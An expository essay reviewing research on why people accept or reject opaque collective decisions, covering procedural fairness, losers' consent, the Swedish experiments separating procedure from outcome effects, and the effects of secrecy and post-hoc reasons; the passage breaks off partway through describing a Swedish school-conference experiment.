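# Why people accept or reject collective decisions they cannot inspect, and what transparency changes

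## What it means to accept a decision you cannot inspect

People often have to live with collective decisions they did not see being made. A committee meets in private, an election office announces a winner, a city runs a formula over a list of projects, or software summarises what thousands of residents want. Since the 1970s, researchers in psychology, law, political science and economics, and more recently in human-computer interaction, have studied why people accept or reject such decisions. Accepting a decision can mean several things, and when studies mix these up, their results seem to conflict even though they only measured different things.

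Suppose a town asks its residents to vote on abolishing the yearly fee for parking permits. Some weeks later, a resident who voted for abolition gets a one-sentence letter saying the proposal failed. The letter doesn't give the vote count, the turnout or any reasons, and next year's fee is due in January.

The resident can still think the result wrong, because agreement is a view about the merits and losing a vote gives her no reason to change hers. *Decision acceptance* is her stated willingness to go along with the result whether or not she likes it. *Compliance* is what she does, which here means paying in January. *Perceived legitimacy* is her belief that the town had the right to settle the matter by vote. She may dislike the result but think a vote was a proper way to decide, and pay. She may also suspect that someone tampered with the count and pay anyway, because the fine costs more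 than the permit. Her neighbour, who voted to keep the fee, may be happy with the result and still park without a permit.

Political scientists take their notion of perceived legitimacy from Max Weber. De Fine Licht and Naurin (2010), in *Open Procedures and public legitimacy*, describe it as a public belief that decision-makers have the right to decide and that people should accept their decisions. They add that compliance does not prove people hold this belief, since people also comply because they fear getting caught.

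Whether the resident *should* go along is a further question. De Fine Licht and Naurin point out that a fall in perceived legitimacy can be good, for instance when openness exposes corruption. Under the standard in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), people must be able to recognise the decider's power as rightfully exercised, which depends partly on getting reasons they can understand and evaluate. The one-sentence letter fails that standard even if every resident pays without complaint.

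### Secret, complicated or unexplained

A decision is *opaque* when the people it affects cannot inspect how it was made. *Deep opacity and AI* (Müller, 2025) treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system, so the parking vote can be opaque to the resident but clear to the clerk who counted the ballots. Secrecy, complexity and missing explanation can each make a decision opaque, and each needs a different remedy.

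A decision is secret when somebody has the information about it and withholds it, and the remedy is to publish the count, the minutes and the individual votes. How well disclosure works depends on who controls it. De Fine Licht and Naurin distinguish openness that decision-makers control from openness that outsiders such as journalists and whistle-blowers force on them, and they give examples of decision-makers evading the first kind. When television cameras entered meetings of the EU's Council of Ministers, the private lunches beforehand grew much longer. Sweden has had far-reaching rules on public access to documents since the eighteenth century, and officials there learned to settle things orally. A commission that investigated Sweden's cold-war cooperation with NATO had to go to London for some of the most important papers because the Stockholm archives did not have them.

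Complexity can make a decision opaque even when nobody is hiding anything. Some Swiss towns let residents vote on how to spend part of the budget. One way to decide the result is the Method of Equal Shares, which divides the budget equally among the voters and spends each voter's share on projects that voter supports. Hänggli Fricker, Wellings and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring legitimacy in a municipal budget decision in Switzerland*, call it more proportional than funding the most popular projects, but also more complex and less transparent. A resident who had every ballot and the full rule might still not see why her project lost. With machine learning, Müller notes, even the experts who built the system may not be able to see why it produced a result. Publishing more material does little to help in such cases. The people affected need a simpler rule, an explanation they can follow,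 or a competent outsider who can check the result for them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates disclosure as only a partial remedy when the volume of material overwhelms reviewers, and gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which has more than 1,250 devices to oversee.

A missing explanation is the easiest problem to fix, because the decider could give reasons but doesn't. Müller calls this shallow opacity and gives the example of a bank that tells a customer "the system has decided" when it could find out the reasons. A paragraph of explanation would remove it, though a sceptical reader can always refuse to believe the reasons given. Reasons also don't provide *verifiability*, the possibility of checking that the decider followed the stated rule. The resident might learn that most voters wanted the fee for road repairs and still be unable to confirm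 that they were a majority.

A decision can be hard to inspect for more than one reason at once. A firm may keep a machine-learning model as a trade secret, and the model might be too complex to understand even if the firm disclosed it.

Calls for "transparency" conflate two remedies. *Process transparency* lets people see how the decision was made, either live (some scholars call this "fishbowl" transparency) or afterwards through records. *Rationale transparency* gives people the facts and reasons behind the decision but keeps the deliberations private. De Fine Licht and Naurin illustrate this with the Swedish parliament, where parties usually settle the outcome behind closed doors and then justify it in public debate.

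A *transparency cue* is weaker than either, since it is only a statement about the process. In an experiment in *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), participants voting on workplace policies read that an AI model had generated the proposals from interviews with people in the study, which is a cue. They could also open other people's profiles, read parts of the interview transcripts and hear the recordings, which gave them access to some of the underlying material. The difference matters because people judge openness largely by what they hear about it.

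### Why the process might matter at all

*Procedural fairness theory* holds that the way a decision is made matters to the resident even if she wanted the fee gone and it stays. The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker started this line of work in the 1970s with experiments on legal disputes. According to MacCoun's (2005) review of the field, *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, they sorted procedures by who has *decision control*, the power to shape the outcome directly, and who has *process control*, influence over the evidence and arguments. Two parties who bargain keep both. In mediation they give up some process control but keep decision control. In an adversarial trial they hand the decision to a judge but keep control of their case. Before an inquisitor who both investigates and rules, they keep neither.

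Thibaut and Walker described legal procedures to American students without using words like "judge" or "lawyer", and a strong majority picked the adversarial procedure as the fairest. Later studies found the same preference in European countries with inquisitorial courts. Respondents in Asian countries tended to split between the adversarial model and mediation.

On their instrumental account, people who must give up the decision want control over the process because it improves their chances of a good result. From the late 1980s, the psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler offered a rival account, in which people also learn from a procedure where they stand in the group. On this view, people look for neutrality, an authority they can trust, and polite, respectful treatment, which they take as a sign of their standing.

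A court reform in New Jersey is some evidence that people want more from a procedure than the result. In the 1980s the state sent smaller car-accident claims to compulsory but non-binding arbitration, hoping to shorten the queue for trials. Private settlements among these cases fell from 92% to 45%, because litigants who would have settled went to the hearing instead. In surveys they rated telling their side of the story above winning and above saving costs. But there is also support for the instrumental account, in which people value having a say because they expect it to improve their result. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, found that having a say makes people think they will get what they want. If so, some of the goodwill that a hearing creates depends on a hope of success that may prove wrong.

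Researchers since then have mostly studied three qualities of a procedure. Voice is the chance to give one's opinion before the decision is made, consistency is the absence of systematic bias, and dignity is recognition as a respected member of society. The resident can learn little about any of them from the parking letter. She had a ballot, but she cannot tell whether the town counted the votes fairly, and a single sentence is a curt way to treat a voter. De Fine Licht and Naurin point out that people can judge a procedure's fairness only if they know about the procedure.

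It helps to distinguish the *objective procedure* (how the decision was actually made) from *perceived procedural fairness* (how fair a person thinks that procedure was), because the two can differ widely when the decision is opaque. Lind and Tyler acknowledged using "procedural justice" to mean the perception, to avoid awkward phrasing, and many others followed.

### One person's permit and everybody's tax

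Most of this research concerns decisions about one person, such as a refused building permit, a traffic stop or a court case, rather than decisions that bind thousands of people, such as a tax rise or a referendum. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, call the first kind implementation decisions and the second policy decisions, and they doubt that findings about one apply to the other.

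The doubt is reasonable. An official who refuses a permit can hear the applicant out, answer her points and treat her courteously, and the applicant can appeal on the facts of her own case. Officials cannot do this for each of ten thousand taxpayers. Each taxpayer has only one vote among many, and officials have to show respect through a public announcement. A policy decision also has many losers at once, and they can see how the others react.

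The evidence on collective decisions was thin for a long time. In 2009 Esaiasson and colleagues reviewed 500 journal articles on procedural fairness. Only 52 reported experiments that varied the objective procedure, and only three of those measured acceptance of the decision. In their own experiments on policy decisions, the result people got mattered more than the procedure.

### Why losers are the test

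*Losers' consent* is acceptance of a result by the people who wanted a different one. The phrase goes back at least to a 1993 article by Richard Nadeau and André Blais. *Losers' Consent* (2005), a comparative study by Christopher Anderson, Blais and three co-authors, treats the ability to accept losing as a central requirement of democracy. Losers have a stronger motive than winners to ask to see the count. Their acceptance is also better evidence of why people accept decisions, because winners got what they wanted and would probably accept the result even if the procedure were bad. When losers accept a result, something other than the result itself must explain it, perhaps the procedure, the reasons given, the size of the majority or resignation.

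Anderson and his co-authors used the European Values Study of 1999–2000 to compare 18 old democracies with 15 post-Communist countries. Election losers showed lower support than winners on every dimension of political support, according to *Losers' Consent*, a summary by the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Anderson and his co-authors also argue that losing does more damage in new democracies, where losers have not yet learned to lose. Moehler's *Free and fair or fraudulent and forged* (2005) found that losers among more than 20,000 respondents in 12 African countries were also less inclined than winners to trust their institutions and consent to the government's authority.

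These surveys record attitudes to a whole political system, but the parking resident could think well of her town's democracy and still reject this result. Experiments instead focus on one decision and measure *outcome favourability*, which is how closely the decision matches what a person wanted, whatever their reason for wanting it. A driver who opposes a congestion tax loses if it passes, whether her reason is to save money or that the tax hits poor commuters hardest. Fulay and colleagues made all 181 of their participants losers by showing each of them decisions that went against their stated preferences.

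### What the measurements can and cannot show

Much of the experimental evidence comes from *vignettes*, short invented scenarios whose details vary at random between respondents. Hänggli Fricker and colleagues gave each of 90 students in Fribourg three scenarios about a town choosing a project. The 16 versions varied who proposed the projects, which of four procedures was used to decide, and whether the winner was a project the student had earlier favoured or opposed. Students then rated statements such as "I would be willing to go along with the decision" on a *survey scale* from 0 to 10. Random assignment shows which details caused differences in the ratings, but the scenarios were hypothetical, so no student actually lost a project they favoured.

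In a *laboratory game*, participants make choices with real stakes, usually small ones. For example, they decide how much of their own money to pay into a common pot under a rule that the researcher varies, and the researcher records what they actually do. The weakness is that the participants are strangers who meet for an hour, don't live in the same town and won't deal with each other again.

*Field experiments* study groups that already exist. Esaiasson and colleagues gave Swedish high-school classes an average of about $290 each and had each class decide whether to donate it to Doctors Without Borders or spend it on a party. They randomly assigned the decision procedure, such as whether students voted directly or left the choice to others. The money and the classmates were real, but the study still measured acceptance with a questionnaire, and students who objected had few ways to defy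 the decision. The main question, "How willing are you to accept and comply with the decision?", combines two of the ideas separated above. Another question, about whether students would comply with the decision or work against it, gave broadly consistent results, but it also relied on what students said they would do.

Studies also label acceptance inconsistently, so the wording of a study's question is a safer guide to what it measured than the name of the variable. MacCoun notes that some studies call acceptance "compliance" although they measured an attitude, and Hänggli Fricker and colleagues count willingness to go along as a form of legitimacy.

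People can tell an interviewer that they accept a decision without having to act on it, and they like to look like good sports. Those who say they reject a decision may not act on that either. *What Electoral Outcomes Foster Electoral Consent and Dissent?* (Blais, Bol and Plescia, 2026) showed 5,370 Germans five invented election results each and asked how acceptable each one was. Because "accept" does not name a behaviour, the survey also asked people who rejected a result how likely they were to join a protest against it. Respondents rated 55% of the results below the midpoint of the scale, but put their chance of protesting above the midpoint for only 23% of all results, or roughly four in ten of those they had rejected. These answers are still predictions, so they don't show how many people would actually protest.

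Evidence on actual behaviour is harder to find, and the results are mixed. Lind and colleagues studied litigants in American federal courts who could accept an arbitrator's award or insist on a trial. Their choices were more closely related to how fair they thought the procedure was (a standardised coefficient of .47) than to the size of the award (.20). Tyler and Yuen Huo surveyed Californians who had dealt with the police or the courts. Trust in the authority's motives and fair treatment predicted acceptance of the outcome (.46 and .32) but predicted compliance much more weakly (.12 and .06). Tyler and Huo argue that force or the fear of punishment can produce compliance without acceptance. Both studies are correlational, so they cannot show that fair treatment caused either response.

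## How much the procedure counts once people know the result

People who win a case tend to remember the hearing as fair, so a survey of litigants cannot easily separate the effect of fair treatment from the effect of winning. An experiment can separate them more easily if the researchers control both the procedure and the result. Esaiasson and colleagues ran 27 such experiments in Sweden and fitted the same causal model to each.

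### Five paths to acceptance

In the simplest form of procedural fairness theory, the objective procedure affects how fair people think the process was (path A), and perceived fairness affects how willing they are to accept the decision (path B). Esaiasson and colleagues added outcome favourability. People who get the result they wanted judge the process to be fairer (path C) and, for reasons unrelated to the process, are also more willing to accept the decision (path D). Path E is the direct effect of the procedure on acceptance. The theory implies that E should be about zero, because the procedure is supposed to affect acceptance through perceived fairness.

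Path C, in which the result affects how fair the procedure seems, is easy to overlook. The resident who lost the parking vote may doubt the count because she lost, and she might have called the same count fair if her side had won.

Each path has a coefficient, which the researchers estimated with a set of linked regressions. They put the explanatory variables on a scale from 0 to 1, so the coefficient for the outcome compares people who got what they wanted with people who did not. Multiplying along a chain and adding the direct path gives the total effect on acceptance:

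Procedure: A × B + E

Outcome: C × B + D

In the first experiment, 312 travellers at Gothenburg's central station read that their municipality had decided whether to ban religious symbols, such as veils and crucifix necklaces, in its schools. Some read that citizens had decided in a referendum, others that expert administrators had. The estimates were A = 0.285, B = 0.378, C = 0.196, D = 0.323 and E = −0.011, which gives:

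Procedure: 0.285 × 0.378 − 0.011 ≈ 0.097

Outcome: 0.196 × 0.378 + 0.323 ≈ 0.397

Getting the preferred result therefore mattered about four times as much as who made the decision.

A government can't set perceived fairness directly. It can only change the procedure and hope that people notice, so path B, though the largest of the five numbers, is not enough reason on its own to advise working on fairness. Here, moving from experts to a referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.285, and a little over a third of that gain carried through to acceptance. A reform that worked only through perceived fairness would have to raise it by 0.397 / 0.378 = 1.05 to match the effect of winning, which is more than the whole scale. Some of the differences in perceived fairness also come from winning and losing, and no procedure can let everybody win.

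B may also be too high. The researchers could randomly assign procedures but not people's perceptions of them, and some people may accept a decision for other reasons and then call the process fair. Esaiasson and colleagues concede that it is probably too simple to assume that perceived fairness affects acceptance and not the reverse. The estimate of the procedure's total effect doesn't depend on that assumption, because it only compares groups randomly assigned to different procedures.

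### What the Swedish experiments did

Eighteen of the 27 experiments used vignettes. Respondents first gave their own opinion on a proposal, then read a list of ways their municipality could decide it, and then learned who had decided and what the result was. Most of these vignettes were about religious symbols. Others were about whether teachers should have the right to confiscate noisy phones, or whether a class should give money to charity or spend it on a celebration.

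In the nine field experiments, 698 pupils in 33 school classes faced that last choice for real. They stated their preference, discussed the options for about twenty minutes and stated it again. Each class then reached its decision by the procedure the researchers had drawn for it.

Fifteen of the comparisons were between a direct vote and a decision by experts or elected representatives. The other twelve kept the same type of procedure but varied how it worked, such as whether pupils could discuss the proposal first, whether they voted secretly or openly, and whether the representatives were chosen by election or lottery.

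Perceived fairness predicted acceptance in all 27 experiments, and the objective procedure changed perceived fairness in 19. Both findings agree with the older research. But the outcome also changed perceived fairness in 25 experiments and directly affected acceptance in 26. The outcome's total effect on acceptance was statistically significant in all 27, while the procedure's was significant in only seven.

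Six of those seven compared a direct vote with decisions by experts or representatives. Most governments can hold a referendum only occasionally, and acceptance rarely depended on whether experts or representatives decided.

The seventh was a field experiment in which the organisers openly interfered by siding with the losing option after a class had voted and making the pupils vote again. Letting the first vote stand raised acceptance by 0.135, the largest effect of procedure in any of the field experiments. This is one result from 210 pupils, but it suggests that people react more to a plainly rigged procedure than to the difference between two respectable ones. Esaiasson and colleagues address their conclusion to a "decent democratic authority", which they think has little to gain from improving its arrangements further.

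### Is the outcome "about twice as strong"?

Esaiasson and colleagues write that the total effect of the outcome is "consistently about twice as strong" as that of the procedure, but their estimates show a much wider gap. The averages here are simple means of the totals they report.

| Experiments | Total effect of procedure | Total effect of outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 0.097 | 0.397 |
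| 18 vignette experiments, average | 0.054 | 0.392 |
| 9 field experiments, average | 0.024 | 0.210 |
| All 27, average | 0.044 | 0.332 |
| National sample (separate experiment) | 0.024 | 0.416 |

Across the 27 experiments, the outcome effect is between seven and eight times the procedure effect. Some procedure effects are negative and cancel out positive ones, but the ratio is still about six if the signs are ignored. The outcome effect is close to twice the procedure effect in only three experiments, one of which is the rigged vote.

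The 27 experiments come from twelve rounds of data collection, and some share respondents, so they are not independent tests. For example, the two experiments with travellers at the station include 312 and 299 people from a single sample of 451. In six of the later experiments, the researchers kept the decision the same for everyone, so winners and losers differed from the start in what they wanted. Neither problem comes close to explaining the sevenfold gap.

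The outcome had a larger effect in the vignettes than in the field experiments. When pupils only imagined a decision about charity or a celebration, the outcome effects were 0.508 and 0.526. When classes made the same choice with real money, the effects in the three matching comparisons were 0.176, 0.262 and 0.155. The vignettes had only 57 and 65 respondents, and the real decisions included a discussion among classmates, which may have made losing easier to accept. But people may also overestimate how much they would mind losing, in which case vignettes exaggerate the effect of the outcome.

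To check whether the pattern held beyond students, the researchers gave one more vignette, about a local ban on begging, to 1,001 Swedes aged 18 to 79 from a randomly recruited panel. Begging was a heated national issue at the time. Respondents thought a referendum was fairer than a decision by the municipal council (A = 0.123), but they were hardly more willing to accept its result. With differently worded questions about fairness and acceptance, the total effect of the procedure fell to 0.004, while that of the outcome was 0.377.

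### Where fair procedures seem to do more

Tyler's surveys of people who had dealt with the police or the courts linked fair treatment to acceptance much more closely. His work on the U.S. Supreme Court is a better comparison with the Swedish experiments, because the people affected never meet the decision-makers. Tyler and Rasinski (1991), in *Procedural Justice, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Acceptance of Unpopular U.S. Supreme Court Decisions*, reanalysed a survey that James Gibson had used to argue that views of the Court's procedures have little effect on compliance. Respondents named the political group they disliked most and imagined it planning a demonstration in their neighbourhood. They said how likely they were to help stop it by illegal means, and how likely they would be to do so if the Court had ruled that it could go ahead.

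Respondents who believed that the Court decides fairly also tended to support it as an institution (a correlation of .42), and those who supported it were slightly more willing to respect the ruling (.15). Tyler and Rasinski concluded that fair procedures increase acceptance indirectly, by building legitimacy. If the effect is only indirect, the correlation between perceived fairness and acceptance should be about .42 × .15 = .06. They observed .05, which was not statistically significant. They therefore agreed with Gibson that the overall link was tiny but disagreed about what it meant. There was also little room for a larger effect, since only 12% of respondents thought they were likely to break the law once the Court had ruled.

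The stronger result is about support for the Court itself, which depended far more on whether people thought it decided fairly than on whether they found its decisions too liberal or too conservative (.42 against .13), though that single question is a crude measure of agreement. Esaiasson and colleagues accept that fair arrangements may build trust in an authority over many years, even if they do little to make people accept a particular decision.

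An average can also hide how much procedure matters to people who lose. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, reviewed results from 45 independent samples, mostly from workplaces, legal disputes and laboratories. Procedural fairness usually made the most difference when the outcome was bad, which also means that the outcome usually mattered less to people who thought the procedure was fair.

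In one experiment, participants did clerical work for either fair or unfair pay. The experimenter also varied how sensitively he treated them and how valid the method for judging their performance was. Those who got unfair pay through an unfair procedure stole the most money. *Interactive Effects of Procedural Justice and Outcome Negativity on Victims and Survivors of Job Loss* (1994) reports a similar pattern in three studies of layoffs, which covered people who had lost their jobs, colleagues who had kept theirs, and employees who knew they would soon have to leave. The worse the outcome seemed to people, the worse they reacted, but only if they thought the procedure was unfair.

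If this pattern held for collective decisions, it would matter a great deal for losers' consent, but Esaiasson and colleagues looked for it in their data and did not find it. Several differences between the two bodies of work could explain this. Brockner and Wiesenfeld were interested in how fair people thought a procedure was, whatever it was actually like. Many of the studies they reviewed measured loyalty to an employer or the wish to leave a job rather than acceptance of a decision. They also tabulated only studies that had found a significant interaction on at least one major measure, so their table cannot show how often researchers looked for one and found nothing.

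### When the result is a moral question

On some issues, people may care so much about the result that no procedure can make them accept one they think is wrong. The psychologist Linda Skitka uses the term *moral mandate* for a strong attitude based on a conviction about right and wrong. Her *value protection model* holds that people are motivated to defend these attitudes because the attitudes are part of their identity. Skitka (2002) tested the model on abortion, civil rights and immigration. In terms of the five paths, the model implies that D is so strong for these people that B hardly matters.

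Skitka, Bauman and Mullen (2016), in *Morality and Justice*, explain why an authority's good reputation doesn't help much either. People who are unsure of the right answer may rely on that reputation to judge whether a decision is sound. People who are certain can judge the authority by its answer, and they take an answer they think is wrong as a sign that the system is broken.

In experiments about a murder trial, respondents thought it unfair to convict a defendant they believed innocent, or to acquit one they believed guilty, whether or not the investigation and trial had been fair. Proper procedure mattered only when they were unsure whether he was guilty. People can also distrust an authority before it rules. In a national survey of 727 Americans, those with stronger moral convictions about physician-assisted suicide had less trust in the Supreme Court to decide on it.

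Napier and Tyler questioned the model in *Does Moral Conviction Really Override Concerns About Procedural Justice?* (2008). Skitka and Mullen answered "yes" in the same journal issue, defending their way of analysing the data in *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns About Procedural Fairness* (2008). Their main evidence was that, among people with strong moral convictions, views of the procedure before the decision had little or no effect on whether they later accepted the result. They conceded that these earlier views sometimes predicted how fair people later thought the procedure was.

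Once people know the result, it has already affected their view of the procedure through path C, so a link between fairness and acceptance at that stage could come entirely from people who liked the decision. Skitka and Mullen have the better test on this point because they asked about fairness before people knew the result.

Experiments that vary the procedure also give their side some support. Mayer, Greenbaum and colleagues (2009), in *When do fair procedures not matter?*, ran two studies with 108 and 277 participants, some of whom had a say before the decision. Having a say did not make the process or the outcome seem fairer when the outcome violated something central to the participant's identity. In that case the procedure fails earlier, at path A.

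This dispute concerns only some collective decisions, because few people hold moral convictions about matters like parking permits. The outcome also dominates when most people have little moral stake in the decision. In the two Swedish vignettes about noisy phones, the outcome effects were 0.398 and 0.466, at least as large as in most of the vignettes about religious symbols.

### Losing again and again

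A fair procedure offers losers the prospect of winning next time, which is worth less to people who keep losing. In early 2019, researchers asked 2,146 people in Ireland to vote in three mock referendums on shortening the waiting time for divorce, lowering the voting age, and removing the constitution's article about women's life within the home. After each vote, the researchers told respondents whether the majority had agreed with them, but they had assigned these wins and losses at random.

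People who lost the first vote were less willing to accept and comply with the result than people who won it, by 1.79 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Among those who lost the third vote, acceptance was lower if they had also lost before, and two earlier losses lowered it about twice as much as one. Perceived fairness fell with every additional loss, although everyone had gone through the same procedure. All three findings are examples of path C. This is a problem for opaque decisions because a group that keeps losing votes it cannot inspect has no way to find out whether its growing suspicion is justified.

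Attitudes to the political system as a whole were more stable. Only people who had lost all three votes differed significantly from those who had won all three, and only slightly, by 0.26 points on an 11-point scale of satisfaction with democracy and by 0.70 points on a trust scale from 0 to 40. Satisfaction with democracy rose in both groups during the survey, but less among the losers. People who lost three times were also the only ones who never won, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a third loss from the effect of never winning. The losses were also hypothetical and came minutes apart, whereas real ones may be years apart and affect people's lives.

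### Whether fairness makes up for losing

Hänggli Fricker and colleagues surveyed winners and losers of a real vote in the Swiss municipality of Ehrendingen, where residents must approve the annual budget. In 2020, residents voted by post because of the pandemic. Among the respondents, 192 had voted for the winning side and 23 against it. The winners rated the fairness of the voting procedure at a median of 9 on an eleven-point scale and the losers at a median of 3, although everyone had used the same procedure. Opponents of the budget may have distrusted the town before the vote, so the gap may not be due only to losing.

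The researchers then asked whether losers who considered the process fair were more willing to accept the budget. The eight losers who considered it fair were not significantly more accepting than the sixteen who considered it unfair (p = 0.099), and they were significantly less accepting than winners who considered it fair (p = 0.005). Hänggli Fricker and colleagues reasonably conclude that a fair process cannot fully compensate for a bad outcome, but their data don't show that it fails to compensate at all. When the researchers ranked all respondents by acceptance, the eight were on average about 43 places above the other losers and 60 places below the winners who considered the process fair. That looks like partial compensation, but eight people are too few to be sure.

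The same team compared the proportional Method of Equal Shares with the usual "greedy" rule, which funds the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. In an experiment with 180 students in Zurich, participants rated Equal Shares fairer, at 3.61 out of 5 against 2.99 for the greedy rule. Their satisfaction under the greedy rule depended heavily on how much money went to projects they had voted for (a coefficient of 1.95). Under Equal Shares, this mattered less than half as much (0.88).

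So a fairer rule may make losing easier to bear, but the students rated their satisfaction, not their acceptance. When they had to choose one of the rules, with their pay depending on the group's choice, the difference in their satisfaction with the two results predicted their choice more strongly than the difference in perceived fairness.

A voting rule can also change how many people lose. When the city of Aarau let residents vote on how to spend 50,000 francs in 2023, Equal Shares funded 17 projects, while the greedy rule would have funded seven. By the researchers' measure, 58% of individuals had their choices represented, compared with 41% under the greedy rule. The Swedish experiments cannot capture this benefit. To isolate the effect of fairness, they rightly controlled the result separately from the procedure, so no procedure could produce more winners than another.

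### What would reconcile the findings

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Across the 27 Swedish experiments, path B, the association between perceived fairness and acceptance, averages about 0.42, which is larger than the average total effect of the outcome. If Esaiasson and colleagues had measured only perceived fairness, as most research on the police, courts and workplaces does, they could have reported that fairness matters more than winning. In the same data, the effect of changing the objective procedure is about a tenth as large. Both numbers can be right, but only the second measures what a government would gain by changing its procedure.

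The type of decision probably explains some of the rest. A manager who lays somebody off or an official who refuses a permit can treat that person well or badly face to face, whereas a referendum and a council vote differ much less in how they treat any one citizen. This would explain why procedure seems to matter a lot in layoffs and little in policy decisions. It is a conjecture, because the layoff studies also measured fairness as people perceived it, which could explain the same difference.

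Fair procedures seem to matter in some high-stakes decisions but not in others. In survey experiments in Switzerland and the United States, discussed by Esaiasson and colleagues, Earle and Siegrist found that procedures made no difference when the issue was important to the people affected. Yet employees who lost their jobs took it better if they thought the procedure was fair. Skitka and colleagues could reconcile these findings with their proposal that people sometimes judge a decision by what they gain or lose, sometimes by what it implies about their standing in a group, and sometimes by whether it is morally right. Respectful treatment can reassure a laid-off employee about her standing, but it gives an opponent of abortion no reason to think that a ruling permitting it is right.

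A single experiment could test most of these explanations. It would apply the same procedures to a personal decision, such as a refused permit, and to a policy that affects everyone, and assign the results at random. At least one procedure would have to be blatantly unfair, since the Swedish findings suggest that such procedures may provoke the largest reactions. The researchers would include winners and ask about fairness before and after announcing the result. An experiment in which everyone loses, like the one by Fulay and colleagues, can show what makes losers more accepting, but not whether the procedure matters more to them than to winners.

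## What secrecy, openness and reasons each do to acceptance

A loser who cannot see how a decision was made still has one piece of evidence about it, which is that she lost. The resident who voted to abolish the parking fee might have thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance of officials rigging the vote. She expected that they would rig it to keep the fee, so she put her chance of losing a rigged vote at 90%. She believed that most of the town agreed with her, so she put her chance of losing an honest count at only 30%. These numbers are made up for illustration.

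Imagine 1,000 such votes. Officials rig 100 of them, and she loses 90 of those. They count the other 900 honestly, and she loses 270. She loses 360 votes in all, a quarter of them because of rigging. So when the letter arrives, her belief that officials rigged the vote should rise from 10% to 25%:

P(rigged, given that she lost) = (0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.09 / 0.36 = 0.25

If she had thought the town was evenly split, she would have expected to lose 450 of the honest votes, and her belief would have risen only to 90 / 540, or about 17%. The officials behaved the same way in both cases, but she is more suspicious in the first because she thinks she has more support.

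If she had won, her belief would have fallen to 10 / 640, or under 2%. Someone who reasons carefully but has only the result to go on should therefore judge the same procedure more harshly after losing, so the effect of outcomes on perceived fairness (path C) need not come from bad temper or self-deception. If she thinks the officials rig either every vote or none, her suspicion also grows with each loss, from 25% after the first to 50% after the second and 75% after the third. This may help explain why perceived fairness fell with each extra loss in the Irish mock referendums.

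People seem to overestimate how many others agree with them. De Fine Licht and Naurin cite the Swedish political scientist Sören Holmberg, who compared the opinions of members of parliament and voters with their estimates of each other's opinions. The politicians' own views predicted their estimates of voters' views better than the voters' actual views did. If people whose careers depend on knowing public opinion make this mistake, a resident who mostly talks to her friends probably makes it too. In that case, she would be less suspicious if the town published a count that she believed.

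An independent check would reassure her more. Suppose an observer reports no problem, and would have caught a rigged count four times out of five. Only 18 of the 90 rigged losses would get past the observer, against 270 honest ones, so her belief that the vote was rigged drops to about 6%, lower than where she started. A letter from the town calling its count open and fair shouldn't change her mind, since officials who had rigged the vote would send the same letter. On this logic, openness reassures people only when it gives them evidence that a cheat would struggle to fake. In experiments, though, people respond to mere statements far more than they should by this reasoning.

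### Negotiating behind closed doors

In 2015 and 2016, large crowds across Europe protested against the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP), a planned trade agreement between the EU and the United States. Critics worried about food safety, labour standards and special protection for investors, and objected to the secrecy of the talks. Even elected representatives could read many of the documents only in a secure room in Brussels. Because critics had so many complaints, the size of the protests is weak evidence of the effect of secrecy alone.

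Juhl and Hilpert (2019), in *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors*, isolated that effect with an invented agreement between the EU and Australia, which they presented to 2,575 members of a representative German panel in July 2017. Half the respondents read about a trade agreement that would probably benefit the German economy but that environmental organisations feared would increase air pollution. The other half read about an environmental agreement, also with one likely benefit and one likely drawback. Some respondents in each half read nothing about the negotiations. Others read that the public had full access to information about each step and that all proposals went online immediately. The rest read that the public had no access and that the results went online only after the talks ended. Respondents then rated the agreement from 1 ("very bad") to 6 ("very good"). The table gives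 the percentage that the researchers' regression model predicted would rate it 4 or higher.

| What respondents read about the talks | Trade agreement | Environmental agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% | 76% |
| Open to the public | 56% | 76% |
| Secret | 36% | 57% |

Secret talks lowered acceptance of either agreement by about 20 percentage points compared with open ones. Juhl and Hilpert's headline figure is 15.9 points, but it averages comparisons with the open group and with the group that read nothing, so it understates the difference between secrecy and openness.

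Openness raised acceptance of the trade agreement but not of the environmental one. Juhl and Hilpert suggest that the environmental agreement was already too popular to gain much. What people assume when told nothing may also matter. After two years of news about TTIP, many Germans probably assumed that trade talks are secret, so openness was new information to them. If they assumed that environmental talks are open, only secrecy would be new information. That would explain why secrecy, compared with saying nothing, lowered acceptance of the environmental agreement by 20 points but of the trade agreement by only 9.

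Juhl and Hilpert describe the effect as independent of the agreement's substance, because everyone read the same description of it. But the description was two sentences long, and real trade agreements run to thousands of pages. Respondents who learned that the talks were secret could reasonably suspect that the rest of the text was worse. Juhl and Hilpert propose a similar explanation, that undesirable clauses are more likely to get into the text when fewer people are watching, but they acknowledge that they can't observe this reasoning directly. Alternatively, people may dislike secrecy itself and rate an agreement lower for it, whatever they expect it to contain. An experiment could separate the two explanations by having a trusted outsider vouch for the full text.

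The respondents were also rating how good the agreement was. None of them had lost anything, and nobody asked whether they would go along with it.

### Reasons given afterwards

A town that doesn't want to open its meetings can still explain its decisions. De Fine Licht and Naurin compare three theories of how people respond to such explanations. If people are purely rational and suspicious, they should dismiss the reasons, because a dishonest decider can give good reasons too. Theories of deliberative democracy predict that people will judge the quality of the reasons instead of the motives behind them, so a convincing argument will persuade them even when it comes from the decider. In procedural fairness theory, a careful explanation also shows respect, which people value even if the argument doesn't persuade them.

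With Peter Esaiasson and Mikael Gilljam, de Fine Licht and Naurin ran an experiment on this with Swedish upper secondary students. The students read about a school conference at which representatives of students and teachers, along with the principal, decided on rules for mobile phones in class and on the right to file formal complaints against teachers. There were five versions:

- The conference met in private and announced its decisions without giving reasons.
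- The conference met in private, and the representatives explained their reasons afterwards.
- The representatives explained their reasons, and students could also watch the conference by webcam.
- As in the webcam version, but students also read an extract in which the representatives exchanged arguments about the common good, acknowledged each other's points and were willing to change their minds.
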